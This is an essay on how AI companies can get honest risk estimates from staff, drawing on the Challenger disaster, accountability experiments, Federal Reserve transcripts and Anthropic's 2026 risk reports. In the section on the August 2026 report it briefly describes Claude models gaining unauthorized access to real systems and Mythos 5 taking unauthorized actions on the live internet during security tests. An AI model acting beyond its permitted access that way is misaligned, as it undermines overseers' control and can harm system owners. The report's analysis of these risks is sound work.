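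The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers' estimates. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least one disaster in 25 flights would have been about 22%, compared with about 1 in 4,000 under the managers' figure.

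Feynman (1987) described in a lecture how he had polled staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. He had asked to meet engineers without their managers, but managers came too. Two hours into a slide presentation, he handed out paper and asked everyone to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. A manager, Judson Lovingood, wrote that the probability could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, Lovingood said he was 100% confident, then "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000.

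The engineers in the poll wrote down a probability 500 times their manager's while the manager was in the room, so this is not a clear example of employees hiding bad news from their boss. It probably helped that everyone wrote at the same time, so nobody could adjust to anybody else's answer. The engineers were also writing for an investigator after a fatal accident, when a high estimate had become the respectable one. Nobody knows what they would have told the same manager a year earlier.

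Feynman's appendix gives a wider range of estimates for the engines. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. So the engineers differed among themselves as well as from the managers, and those whose employer sold the engines gave a risk about 33 times smaller than those at Marshall did. This ordering is consistent with people leaning toward whoever they depend on, but also with people coming to trust an engine they build.

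Feynman theorized that the managers' estimates were low because their audience was Congress. To win funding after the Moon landings, NASA had exaggerated how cheaply and how often the shuttle would fly. Its leaders then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties, so that they could be more "honest" when they asked for money. In his view, the managers could sincerely report a very low estimate because they had a reason to avoid learning anything that would raise it. Feynman admitted that many people had told him the theory was wrong.

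His own investigation found a case that doesn't fit this explanation well. The team responsible for the shuttle's flight computers depended on the same Congress, yet its engineers and managers communicated well and did not relax their standards. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would. So pressure from Congress can't explain the gap by itself, unless good working practices can protect a team from it.

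Harry Jones offers another explanation in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. He traces the problem to the 1960s, when a NASA analysis put the Apollo program's chance of success below 5%. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analyses. When NASA later needed a figure for a shuttle flight that would carry plutonium, it decided to assume a booster failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, although the historical rate was about 1 in 40. A separate internal analysis put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Some managers who gave that figure may have had no estimate of their own and been repeating an official assumption.

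Others may have been stating a requirement rather than an estimate. Feynman quotes a NASA document that gives the probability of success for a crewed flight as "necessarily very close to 1.0", and asks whether this means that it is close to 1 or that it ought to be. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones describes, found that the managers had followed the rules as they understood them. Damage to the booster seals had occurred on flight after flight without disaster, which was enough to make people regard it as normal even without an audience.

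The engineers were too optimistic as well. In 2011 Florida Today reported on a new NASA risk analysis (quoted in Pearlman, 2011) that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's. If managers had adopted the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, they would have corrected most of their error but still been wrong by a factor of ten. Changing the audience would not have corrected the rest, because none of the people whose estimates Feynman recorded believed the risk was close to 1 in 10.

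### A simple model of agreement

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A respondent wants to tell the truth but also wants to agree with the audience. The held estimate is p, the audience's view is a, and w is the weight the respondent puts on agreement compared with truth. The respondent picks the report r that minimizes

(r − p)² + w(r − a)²,

so that small departures from either goal cost little and large ones cost a lot. The solution is

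r = (p + w·a)/(1 + w).

If an engineer believes the risk is 20% and answers to leaders who believe it is 2%, the engineer reports (20 + 2)/2 = 11% when w = 1 and 6.5% when w = 3.

Tetlock's data give a rough idea of w for people with little at stake. If participants imagined their liberal partner at the top of the seven-point scale and their conservative partner at the bottom, they moved about 31% of the way toward the liberal and 11% toward the conservative. Those shifts correspond to weights of about 0.46 and 0.13, and with those weights the engineer would report between 14% and 18%. The weights would be larger if participants had imagined more moderate partners.

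Someone who receives the engineer's 11% cannot infer the 20% from it, because people with other beliefs would give the same answer. A person who believes 11% and doesn't care about agreement would report 11%, and so would a person who believes 29% and gives agreement a weight of 2.

A known audience also makes people seem to agree more than they do. If a second engineer believes 4%, with the same weight of 1, the two engineers report 11% and 3%, and their disagreement shrinks from 16 percentage points to 8. A drafter who sees the answers cluster near the leadership's view may take this as a sign that the view is right, even though the view itself caused some of the clustering.

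The model may understate the distortion for small probabilities. People often think about rare events in ratios, such as "ten times as likely", and would then compromise on a geometric average. With equal weights, the first engineer would report the square root of 20% × 2%, or about 6.3%.

The model also assumes that p stays fixed, but the 1989 experiment suggests that an audience can change it. Some people also want to disagree. If the first engineer considers the leadership's involvement illegitimate and has a weight of −0.2, the reported estimate rises to 24.5%, which is higher than the engineer believes.

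### Which way staff estimates lean

Employees of AI companies rarely have to guess what their employer thinks. Anthropic had published its February ratings before it asked staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and employees who hadn't read them could still have learned the company's view from meetings and launch plans.

Commercial pressure lowers estimates. A high estimate can lead to more safeguards, a later release and worse quarterly results, and the person who gives it may own shares in the company. This pressure can work without anyone asking for a low number, because respondents only need to notice that a high answer brings a follow-up message, as it did in the Opus 4.6 survey, and a low one does not.

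Pressure can also push estimates up. Some AI companies recruit people who worry about catastrophe, and on a team of such people, someone who gives a very low number can look complacent. Tetlock and Mellers describe how an intelligence analyst who overestimated an enemy can claim to have made the right mistake, because underestimating the enemy would have been far worse. A safety researcher who believes the risk is 3% might similarly report 10% for fear that the company would drop a safeguard if it saw the lower number. The motive may be admirable, but the reported number then combines an estimate with a decision about how careful to be. Tetlock and Mellers also cite experiments in which accountability made people more averse to risk and ambiguity in general.

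Pride in a model affects what staff say about its abilities. Someone who spent a year training a model may enjoy saying that it can do a colleague's job. Employees' early claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions fit this pattern, though honest excitement would lead to the same claims. Arguments that a model is dangerous usually rest on its abilities, so pride can unintentionally raise a risk rating.

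These pressures can act on the same person. An engineer might privately think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task and, if it can, a 10% chance that someone causes a disaster with it, which makes a combined risk of 3%. The engineer reports the first figure as 50% out of pride and the second as 2% out of loyalty. The combined risk is then 1%, a third of what the engineer believes, even though the first figure was inflated.

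Departments matter too, if AI companies resemble Brown's advertising agencies. Suppose two employees both believe 10% and have a weight of 1. One works on a product team where the accepted view is 1%, and reports 5.5%. The other works on a safety team where it is 30%, and reports 20%. Their manager sees a nearly fourfold difference, even though both believe the same number. The average of the two reports is about 13%, fairly close to 10%, but only because these numbers happen to balance. With three product people for each safety person, the average would be about 9%, and with the proportions reversed, about 16%.

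I expect downward pressure to be stronger for the final rating, because a release depends on it, and upward pressure to be stronger for questions about what a model can do. No published data from an AI company settle this. A company that assumes its staff understate risk and doubles every answer could easily make its estimates worse.

### From students to experts

Experiments on students are not a reliable guide to the size of these effects at AI companies. Tetlock's participants expected one conversation about politics with a stranger, whereas an engineer expects to work for the same manager next year and has pay, promotion and friendships at stake. City Ethics reports Haidt's objection that Tetlock's studies excluded self-interest and strong emotion, and that people are even less likely to think openly when these make them want a particular conclusion.

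But experts usually know more about the subject than students do and hold firmer opinions. In the 1989 experiment, participants who had recorded their opinions before writing down their thoughts did not shift significantly toward their partner's view. Staff who have argued about a model for months may resist their leaders' view in the same way, though they may then focus on defending what they have already said.

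An engineer also has several audiences at once, including teammates, a manager, the chief executive and, less directly, courts, investors and the press. Tetlock told Beck that this is one reason there is a "big gap" between the laboratory and the world. Researchers can tell conformity from self-criticism in a laboratory, but a politician who moves toward the voters may be a coward or may be listening to them. Likewise, an engineer who lowers an estimate after talking to the head of research may have given in or learned something.

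Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 accountability experiments published up to 2016, and at least a dozen of the studies they list concern auditors, who have to judge companies that pay them. Of the experiments described here, Brown's is the closest to an AI company's problem, because participants made numerical predictions about their own firm's kind of product. It supports the idea that professionals lean toward the people they answer to, but gives less reason to hope that accountability will make them more accurate.

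Of Tetlock's two findings, the benefit of an unknown audience is less certain to apply here, because it consists of more complex thinking, which may not give a company the better estimates it needs. The pull of a known audience only requires that people like to agree with those around them, which experts presumably do too.

### Choosing a reader

Once a company has published a model's risk rating, staff know its leaders' view of that model, but the leaders can still withhold their view of the next one. The political scientist Alexander George recommended something similar for governments, which he called multiple advocacy. People from different parts of an organization argue for different positions in a structured debate, while the top leaders keep their own views to themselves. Psych Safety notes that Tetlock singled this out as especially worth studying. At an AI company, the chief executive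 would not comment on the model's risk, in meetings or on internal message boards, until staff had answered the survey.

The company also has to choose who reads the individual answers. If it picks a well-informed reviewer with no known position on the risks but forwards every answer to the chief executive the next day, employees will write for the chief executive. It would do better to tell employees exactly who will see what, and to send leaders only the distribution of answers and the reasons given.

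Having only the safety team review the estimates wouldn't stop respondents from tailoring them to please their audience. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts wholly controlled by their political masters may become sycophants, but analysts who answer only to each other may start writing only for each other. Members of a safety team know one another's views at least as well as they know the chief executive's. Including reviewers from product and infrastructure teams, whose opinions differ, would make it harder for respondents to guess which answer will please.

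## Deciding when to ask

Even if a company picks a good reader for its staff's estimates, it can get poor answers by asking too late. Suppose the hypothetical engineer puts a model's risk at 3% in March, while it is still in training. By May the engineer has told colleagues that the model looks fine, the sales team has promised it to customers, and anyone who says 3% will have to explain why they didn't speak up sooner. The engineer's answer may drop to 1% without any new evidence about the model.

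### Before and after taking a position

In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder trial and judged the defendant. Psych Safety notes that telling participants they would have to justify their judgments made them more willing to revise their first impressions, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. An AI company should therefore tell staff before testing starts that it will ask for their estimates and reasons. If it waits until a week before the survey, most of them will already have made up their minds.

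The 1989 experiment on political opinions tested commitment differently. Before asking for any opinions, Tetlock and colleagues told all participants whether they would have to explain theirs. Half then wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and half did so afterwards. Among people who expected a partner with unknown views, those who wrote first averaged 2.05 on the seven-point complexity scale, compared with 1.39 for those who rated first. After taking a position, people mostly listed reasons for it. In this mostly liberal group, those who rated first wrote 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 for those who wrote first.

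The order made no significant difference to people who expected no conversation, so giving a rating seems to narrow people's thinking only when they expect to defend it. This suggests that a company can ask staff for an early number without making them defensive, as long as they don't expect to have to stand by it.

However, only the people who wrote first shifted their views significantly toward those of a partner whose politics they knew. Time to reflect is most useful when staff don't know what the reader thinks, because those who do know may use it to talk themselves into agreeing.

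### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one has already chosen it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked business students to play a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Everyone then heard how the chosen division had done and split another $20 million between the two. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while students whose predecessor had picked it gave it about $9 million.

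Pressure from above can make people defend an earlier decision more firmly. In an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), which Tetlock and colleagues describe, participants put the most extra money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. Accountable participants also found it harder than others to write off money already spent and to admit a mistake. An engineer who has vouched for a model and faces a tough committee just before launch is in a similar position, and may defend the original estimate more firmly instead of giving the more candid one the committee wanted.

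In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) tested ways to reduce spending on a failing product. Participants chose a product to support, learned that it had sold poorly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. They spent less if they had set a minimum target in advance, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Anthropic's February survey had no preset minimum for the number of yeses.

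Participants in all three experiments divided an imaginary budget, which is a different task from an engineer's estimating a probability. The experiments are better evidence that people judge their own choices leniently than of how much a risk estimate would change.

### A model's calendar

The pressures on an estimate change as a model moves toward release. The table is a general sketch, and its steps follow Anthropic's practice of deploying its frontier models internally before releasing them.

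| Point | What staff know | What they have committed to | What a high answer would delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Scores of unfinished versions | A budget and a training method | Internal use |
| Start of internal use | A short trial, a few tests | Plans to use the model in their own work | Colleagues' access to a better tool |
| Testing | Test results, weeks of daily use | Opinions they have voiced to colleagues | A planned release date |
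| Release decision | Nearly everything they will know before the public gets the model | A draft rating and promises to customers | A launch that may be days away |
| Publication | The same, plus reviewers' comments | A rating in print | Little, unless the company withdraws the model |
| Later review | Months of public use, any incidents | A rating that outsiders have quoted | Perhaps the next model |

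A high risk estimate causes the least trouble at the times near the top of the table, when staff know the least. At the times near the bottom, staff know the most and a high estimate can no longer delay the release, but they may have a published rating to defend.

Companies should pay particular attention when internal use begins, because a model can already do harm inside the company. Anthropic now holds a formal review before this step. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August 2026 risk report, the review has a "much shorter duration" out of practical necessity and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Most or all of the evidence comes from versions of the model saved earlier in training. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps happen at this point, since internal deployment could be the biggest danger.

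A company that surveys staff only before a public release will never ask about some of its strongest models. The August report describes Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions the company doesn't intend to release. Anthropic first deployed Model 2 internally on a limited basis, in places with better controls. The Next Web reports that the model has not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

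### The cost of asking early

Staff who are surveyed early have barely used the model, so some will judge it by its predecessor and others by one impressive demonstration. For example, employees' early claims about Claude Mythos Preview's research turned out to be overstated.

Whether early answers are still worth having depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Here is an invented example. Twenty-five employees estimate the chance that a model can do some dangerous task. Early on, their answers scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. By the release decision the scatter has fallen to 4 points, but pressure pulls everyone's answer down by 3. The typical error of the average answer is

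√(shared error² + scatter²/number of people),

which is √(0 + 100/25) = 2 points early and √(9 + 16/25) ≈ 3.1 points late. The inexperienced group does better because individual mistakes largely cancel out, whereas a common pull does not.

But early respondents may share a mistake, for instance because they have all seen the same misleading demonstration. If that mistake typically shifts their answers by 4 points in either direction, the early survey's error rises to √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.5 points, and the late survey is better. A company usually can't tell which case it is in, so it has good reason to ask at both times.

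Asking twice can also help detect pressure. A person with a well-founded estimate can't expect to revise it in a particular direction. If an engineer says 3% today but already expects to say 1% at release, today's answer should be lower. Over many models, revisions should therefore average about zero. If estimates nearly always fall as the release date approaches, staff are either too alarmed at the start or too accommodating at the end. A third survey a few months after release can help distinguish these explanations, because estimates that rise again after the launch probably fell because of pressure.

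This check only works if the question stays the same and the company includes models it never released. If it leaves those out, the record will be missing the models that worried people most. The question should also be about something fixed, such as whether the model can do a specified task, because the chance of a disaster "by December" falls as December gets closer.

In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This is a weaker reason not to repeat a short survey, which takes far less work than a full set of tests.

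### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026, but the report covers the company's models and actions only as of July 15. This 30-day gap is the longest that Anthropic allows. It introduced the coverage date in the policy version that took effect on July 8, so that drafters could be thorough without having to add recent developments at short notice. The gap was longer for the pilot sabotage report, which Anthropic (2025) based largely on evidence up to August 20 and finalized on October 26.

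A risk rating can go out of date within a month. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards in all of these tests, but that they had internet access by mistake in the incidents Anthropic disclosed and by design in the institute's test.

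Anthropic took such disclosures into account, as its policy permits, and raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". If it had considered only what it knew on July 15, the rating would probably not have changed.

The published ratings in the two reports compare as follows:

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
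|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Three of the four ratings rose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) counts only two and says automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February.

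The misalignment rating rose even though Anthropic had narrowed the category. In February, the company's description of sabotage included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. The August version excludes honest mistakes, according to Mowshowitz.

The same rating had already caused confusion on June 25, when Anthropic corrected the alignment risk rating in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. The original "low" may have been a simple slip, but seven weeks later it was the company's official rating.

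Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating of the risk from known kinds of weapons to "low". From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

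The company later used a model to search the conversations, and staff read 62 flagged ones that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. That doesn't make the February estimate right, because the estimate was about what could have happened while the filters were off.

### Thresholds that moved between answers

Anthropic reworded two capability thresholds between the reports. It changed the one for new biological and chemical weapons on May 26 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic concedes that its models may significantly help dangerous groups, so an employee could reasonably have answered yes to the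 old wording and no to the new one without changing their beliefs about the models.

Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research on April 2 and again on July 8, a week before the coverage date. The July revision settles how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together make AI development 9 times as effective each year, so doubling the pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Suppose that without AI's help the figure would have fallen to 3, and that AI brings it back up to 9. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, since two years at 3 times make 9 times. But the observed pace has not changed, so the model has not crossed the threshold.

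Anthropic's reason is sensible, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may simply continue. But an employee who said in June that AI was doubling the company's progress could have meant a steady pace, so the company can't count that answer toward the July threshold without asking again.

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz thinks companies sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a decision is pending. Anthropic logs its changes publicly and has published comparisons of old and new wordings, which makes it harder to weaken a rule unnoticed. Nothing it has published shows that it reworded either threshold to get a particular model through.

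### Candor or a careless first estimate

The August corrections can be taken as evidence of candor. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating even though it thought its arguments probably supported the lower one. It also revised a February rating that outsiders could hardly have challenged, because they didn't know about the contractors' conversations. Mowshowitz, who would put the misalignment risk at "medium", still thought modestly better of the company after reading the report, assuming it hadn't left out anything worse.

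They can also be taken as evidence that the first estimates were made with too little checking. When Anthropic published its February rating, the filters had been off for about nine months, and it hadn't examined that part of its operations. Similarly, the earliest security incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The possibility of undetected incidents justified more uncertainty in August, but it had existed in February too.

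Both interpretations are probably right, since a company can be honest about a mistake it should have avoided. The revised weapons rating is stronger evidence of a poor first estimate than the other two increases, because it concerns the same models at the same date. The other two may partly reflect more capable models.

The February ratings may have been too low because staff misjudged the risk or because they reported less than they believed, and Anthropic has published no individual estimates from February that would settle which. An earlier survey might have caught the error if someone had worried about the contractor platforms and kept quiet as publication approached, but not if nobody had thought about them. By August staff certainly disagreed, though the one-word rating didn't show it. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report using internal messages and documents, and the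 published review describes the decision to raise the risk level as "genuinely contested inside the company".

### Recording estimates and asking again

A company should collect its first estimates before it sets a release date, and preferably before most staff start using the model. A short trial would give a few dozen respondents some experience with the model, and the form should record how many hours each has spent using it. Respondents should write down reasons for and against a high estimate before giving a number. The company should also tell them that the number is provisional and that nobody will ask them to defend it.

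It should then save the answers in a file with the exact question, the date and the current wording of any threshold, in a way that would reveal later changes. One simple method is to compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents, and send the hash to the board. The board can later confirm that the file is unchanged without having seen the answers in the meantime.

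The same people should answer the same question just before the release decision and again about three months after release. If the company has reworded a threshold, they should answer under both wordings. They should write fresh reasons before they see their earlier answer, so that they don't simply justify it. Repeating the question this way would make changes in staff opinion much easier to interpret. In February, Anthropic reported that none of sixteen respondents thought AI could potentially replace junior employees within several months. Mowshowitz writes that by August substantial numbers of its engineers were saying it could. Better models could explain the difference, but so could different respondents, a different question or the follow-up conversations.

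Finally, the company should publish the results of every round and explain the changes. When METR updated its review of the February report, it posted both versions with an appendix on how they differ. For staff estimates, the company could count how many people changed their answer because of new evidence, a misread question, or a changed threshold. It should look most closely at people who lowered their estimate shortly before release and can't name anything new they learned about the model.

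## Deciding whether to attach names

A company that asks the same people the same question three times has to know which answers came from the same person. The simplest way is to record names, but an engineer who privately puts the risk at 3% may then report 1%. If the company leaves names off, the engineer has less to fear, but nobody can go back and ask what the answer meant.

### Who can connect an answer to a person

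Everyone who reads a named answer knows who gave it. A confidential answer, unlike an anonymous one, depends on a promise not to reveal the respondent's name. The respondent has to trust whoever made that promise, any successor, and anyone with the power to force either of them to reveal it.

Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 was not anonymous, since the company knew which five people to contact about their worrying answers.

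Leaving names off the form may not hide who gave each answer. Suppose a company surveys 16 people from four teams and records each person's team and one of three levels of seniority. That makes 12 combinations. Even if people are spread as evenly as possible, eight will be alone in their combination, and anyone with a staff directory can identify them. The other eight form four pairs, and each member of a pair can work out the other's answer by ruling out their own.

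An anonymous answer can still identify the person who gave it. If the person who reported a 700% productivity gain in the Opus 4.6 survey had told colleagues about the gain, those colleagues would recognize the answer. Unusual reasons and favorite phrases can identify people too. A company can also reveal individual answers by reporting a group's result, such as that all four people on the infrastructure team answered yes.

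A company that wants at least five people in every group it reports can divide 16 respondents into three groups at most. It could perhaps report results by seniority, but not by seniority and team. It shouldn't publish the overall total along with the results for all but one group, because readers can work out the missing group's results by subtraction.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Some of the best evidence on names comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, because its members learned unexpectedly that the public would be able to read what each of them had said. The committee brings together seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks, and 12 of these 19 members vote at each meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased.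 In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

Committee members had always known what their colleagues said. The change also let outsiders match names to arguments, after a five-year delay. It is therefore better evidence about publishing named estimates than about removing names from a form.

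FOMC members disagreed more in discussion than in their official votes, which were public throughout. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that from 1989 to 1997 voting members spoke against the interest rate that Chairman Alan Greenspan proposed 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote spoke against the proposal 19.3% of the time. (Meade first reported the rates of spoken disagreement as 28% and 34%, then corrected both.) Part of the gap may be harmless, since a member who wants a slightly different rate may not think it worth a formal dissent. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found a dissent rate of 9% in official decisions and 40% in the justices' private votes.

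Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, found that once members knew about the transcripts, they voiced less disagreement about both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about its likely next move. The drop remained when Meade and Stasavage allowed for economic conditions. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give counts from Meade's data. Voting members voiced disagreement 48 times out of 325 (14.8%) in the four years before 1993 and 27 times out of 320 (8.4%) in the four years after it.

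The transcripts probably don't explain all of that fall. Official votes were public both before and after 1993, so publishing the discussions shouldn't have affected them, yet official dissents fell from 35 to 13. Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes in their statistical model, but the raw counts suggest that something else was also making members more likely to agree. Easier decisions don't seem to be the reason, because the committee changed interest rates twice as often in the later period.

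Swank and colleagues think that members moved some of their arguments to meetings without transcripts. They quote Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, who described a board meeting the day before the committee met. Greenspan told the governors which way he was leaning, and they had a serious exchange of views. The regional presidents did not take part. The governors' spoken dissents in the official meetings fell from 17 to 5, which fits this explanation, although Meyer's account covers only the end of the period. A company that publishes named risk estimates could find that its staff move their serious disagreements to unrecorded conversations.

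### Better preparation and less discussion

Publicity also seems to have made members prepare more. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analyzed what the 19 members serving in late 1993 said in the four years before and after the change. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare remarks in advance, from the more spontaneous discussion of interest rates. The average changes per member were:

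| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (not significant) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (not significant) | −29.4% |
| Numbers quoted | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members gave longer speeches with more data and asked each other fewer questions when they discussed what to do. Some of the fall in the number of statements may be an artifact of editing. The Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

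Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with members who had 20 more years of Federal Reserve experience to separate the effect of publicity from other changes in those years. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to build. They quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who said that a young, career-minded president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more mildly.

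Relative to veterans, newcomers quoted more numbers in the discussion of the economy after 1993, by 48% of the earlier average, and covered a wider range of topics. In the discussion of interest rates, they asked fewer questions, by 52% of the earlier average, and made 34% fewer statements. Their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5%, but this result is weak because it comes from a model that infers dissent from the topics a member talked about. When the researchers used Meade's record of who had actually voiced dissent, the difference was not significant.

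Hansen and colleagues then measured members' influence by checking whether other members later talked about the same topics. From one meeting to the next, newcomers' influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the measure. The researchers concluded that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity hurt. That may be right, but a topic can catch on because it is safe to discuss, and influential members aren't necessarily accurate.

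*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to estimate the accuracy of 5,570 recommendations made by members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between 1970 and 2008. After members' recommendations became public, disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 points among regional presidents. The researchers used a model of how members form and express their views to estimate how often each recommendation suited the state of the economy. They estimate that publicity made recommendations worse in booms, better in recessions, and better overall. In the model, members who want to look competent and unbiased suppress their personal preference for high or low rates, which improves their recommendations more than conformity worsens them.

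So a drop in disagreement doesn't prove that judgments got worse. But this result depends on the model, and on treating both kinds of policy error as equally bad. An AI company would usually consider a missed danger much worse than a false alarm, so it loses more when a lone dissenter keeps quiet.

### Named and anonymous forecasters

Attaching names can also push people away from the consensus. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied economists whose annual forecasts appeared in Business Week. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. Lamont told The University of Chicago Magazine that forecasters get paid for their reputation, that is, for improving their firm's image or bringing in clients. A bold forecast attracts attention, and an established forecaster can presumably survive being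 wrong.

The economist Tom Stark repeated the test with a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which publishes individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Stark reported results that contradicted Lamont's and pointed to a difference in the surveys' methods. Anonymity could explain the conflict, since forecasters can't build a public reputation from forecasts published under code numbers. But the surveys also differ in who takes part and when they answer, and forecasters weren't randomly assigned to them.

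Hansen and colleagues review theories that suggest why attaching names can raise some estimates and lower others. In these theories, people who are unsure of their ability tend to conform, while confident people may exaggerate to show how much they know. If this holds at an AI company, signing a form might lead a new hire to report 1% instead of 3%, and a well-known safety researcher to report 20% instead of 10%. A company can't correct for this by adjusting every named estimate in the same direction.

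### Surveys of people close to AI development

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic do not appear to have published any anonymous survey of their own staff's estimates of catastrophic risk. The closest substitutes are three surveys of people who work on AI risk, including some employees of these companies.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people, including researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people answered, and their estimates had a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%. Bensinger published the answers without names. Respondents could choose whether to state their employer, but 17 left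 it blank and none named DeepMind.

The overall figures depended heavily on who answered. The median was 70% among people who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who said they worked at OpenAI. Another survey, with 75 respondents from a partly overlapping set of organizations, found a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. That question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have made the estimates higher. But only one of the 43 people who stated an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The form also offered 14 answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

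In April 2023, 23 employees of Conjecture, a small AI safety company, estimated the chance of human extinction from AI. The median estimate was 70% for AI getting out of control, and 80% when the question included misuse. One person rejected the premise and two answered only one of the questions. Conjecture's founders started the company believing that very powerful AI might arrive soon. People who shared that belief were more likely to join, so high estimates from its staff were predictable whatever the true risk.

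These two surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because respondents in 2021 had never used ChatGPT and GPT-4 was about a month old when Conjecture surveyed its staff.

In the third survey, from February 2026, people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question wasn't limited to AI. Among the 59 who agreed to let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

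Respondents could keep answers they found embarrassing out of the published results, so the published median is much less exact than it looks. Suppose 20 more people had answered but refused publication. Including their answers would lower the median to no less than 14% if all 20 were very low, or raise it to no more than 50% if all 20 were very high.

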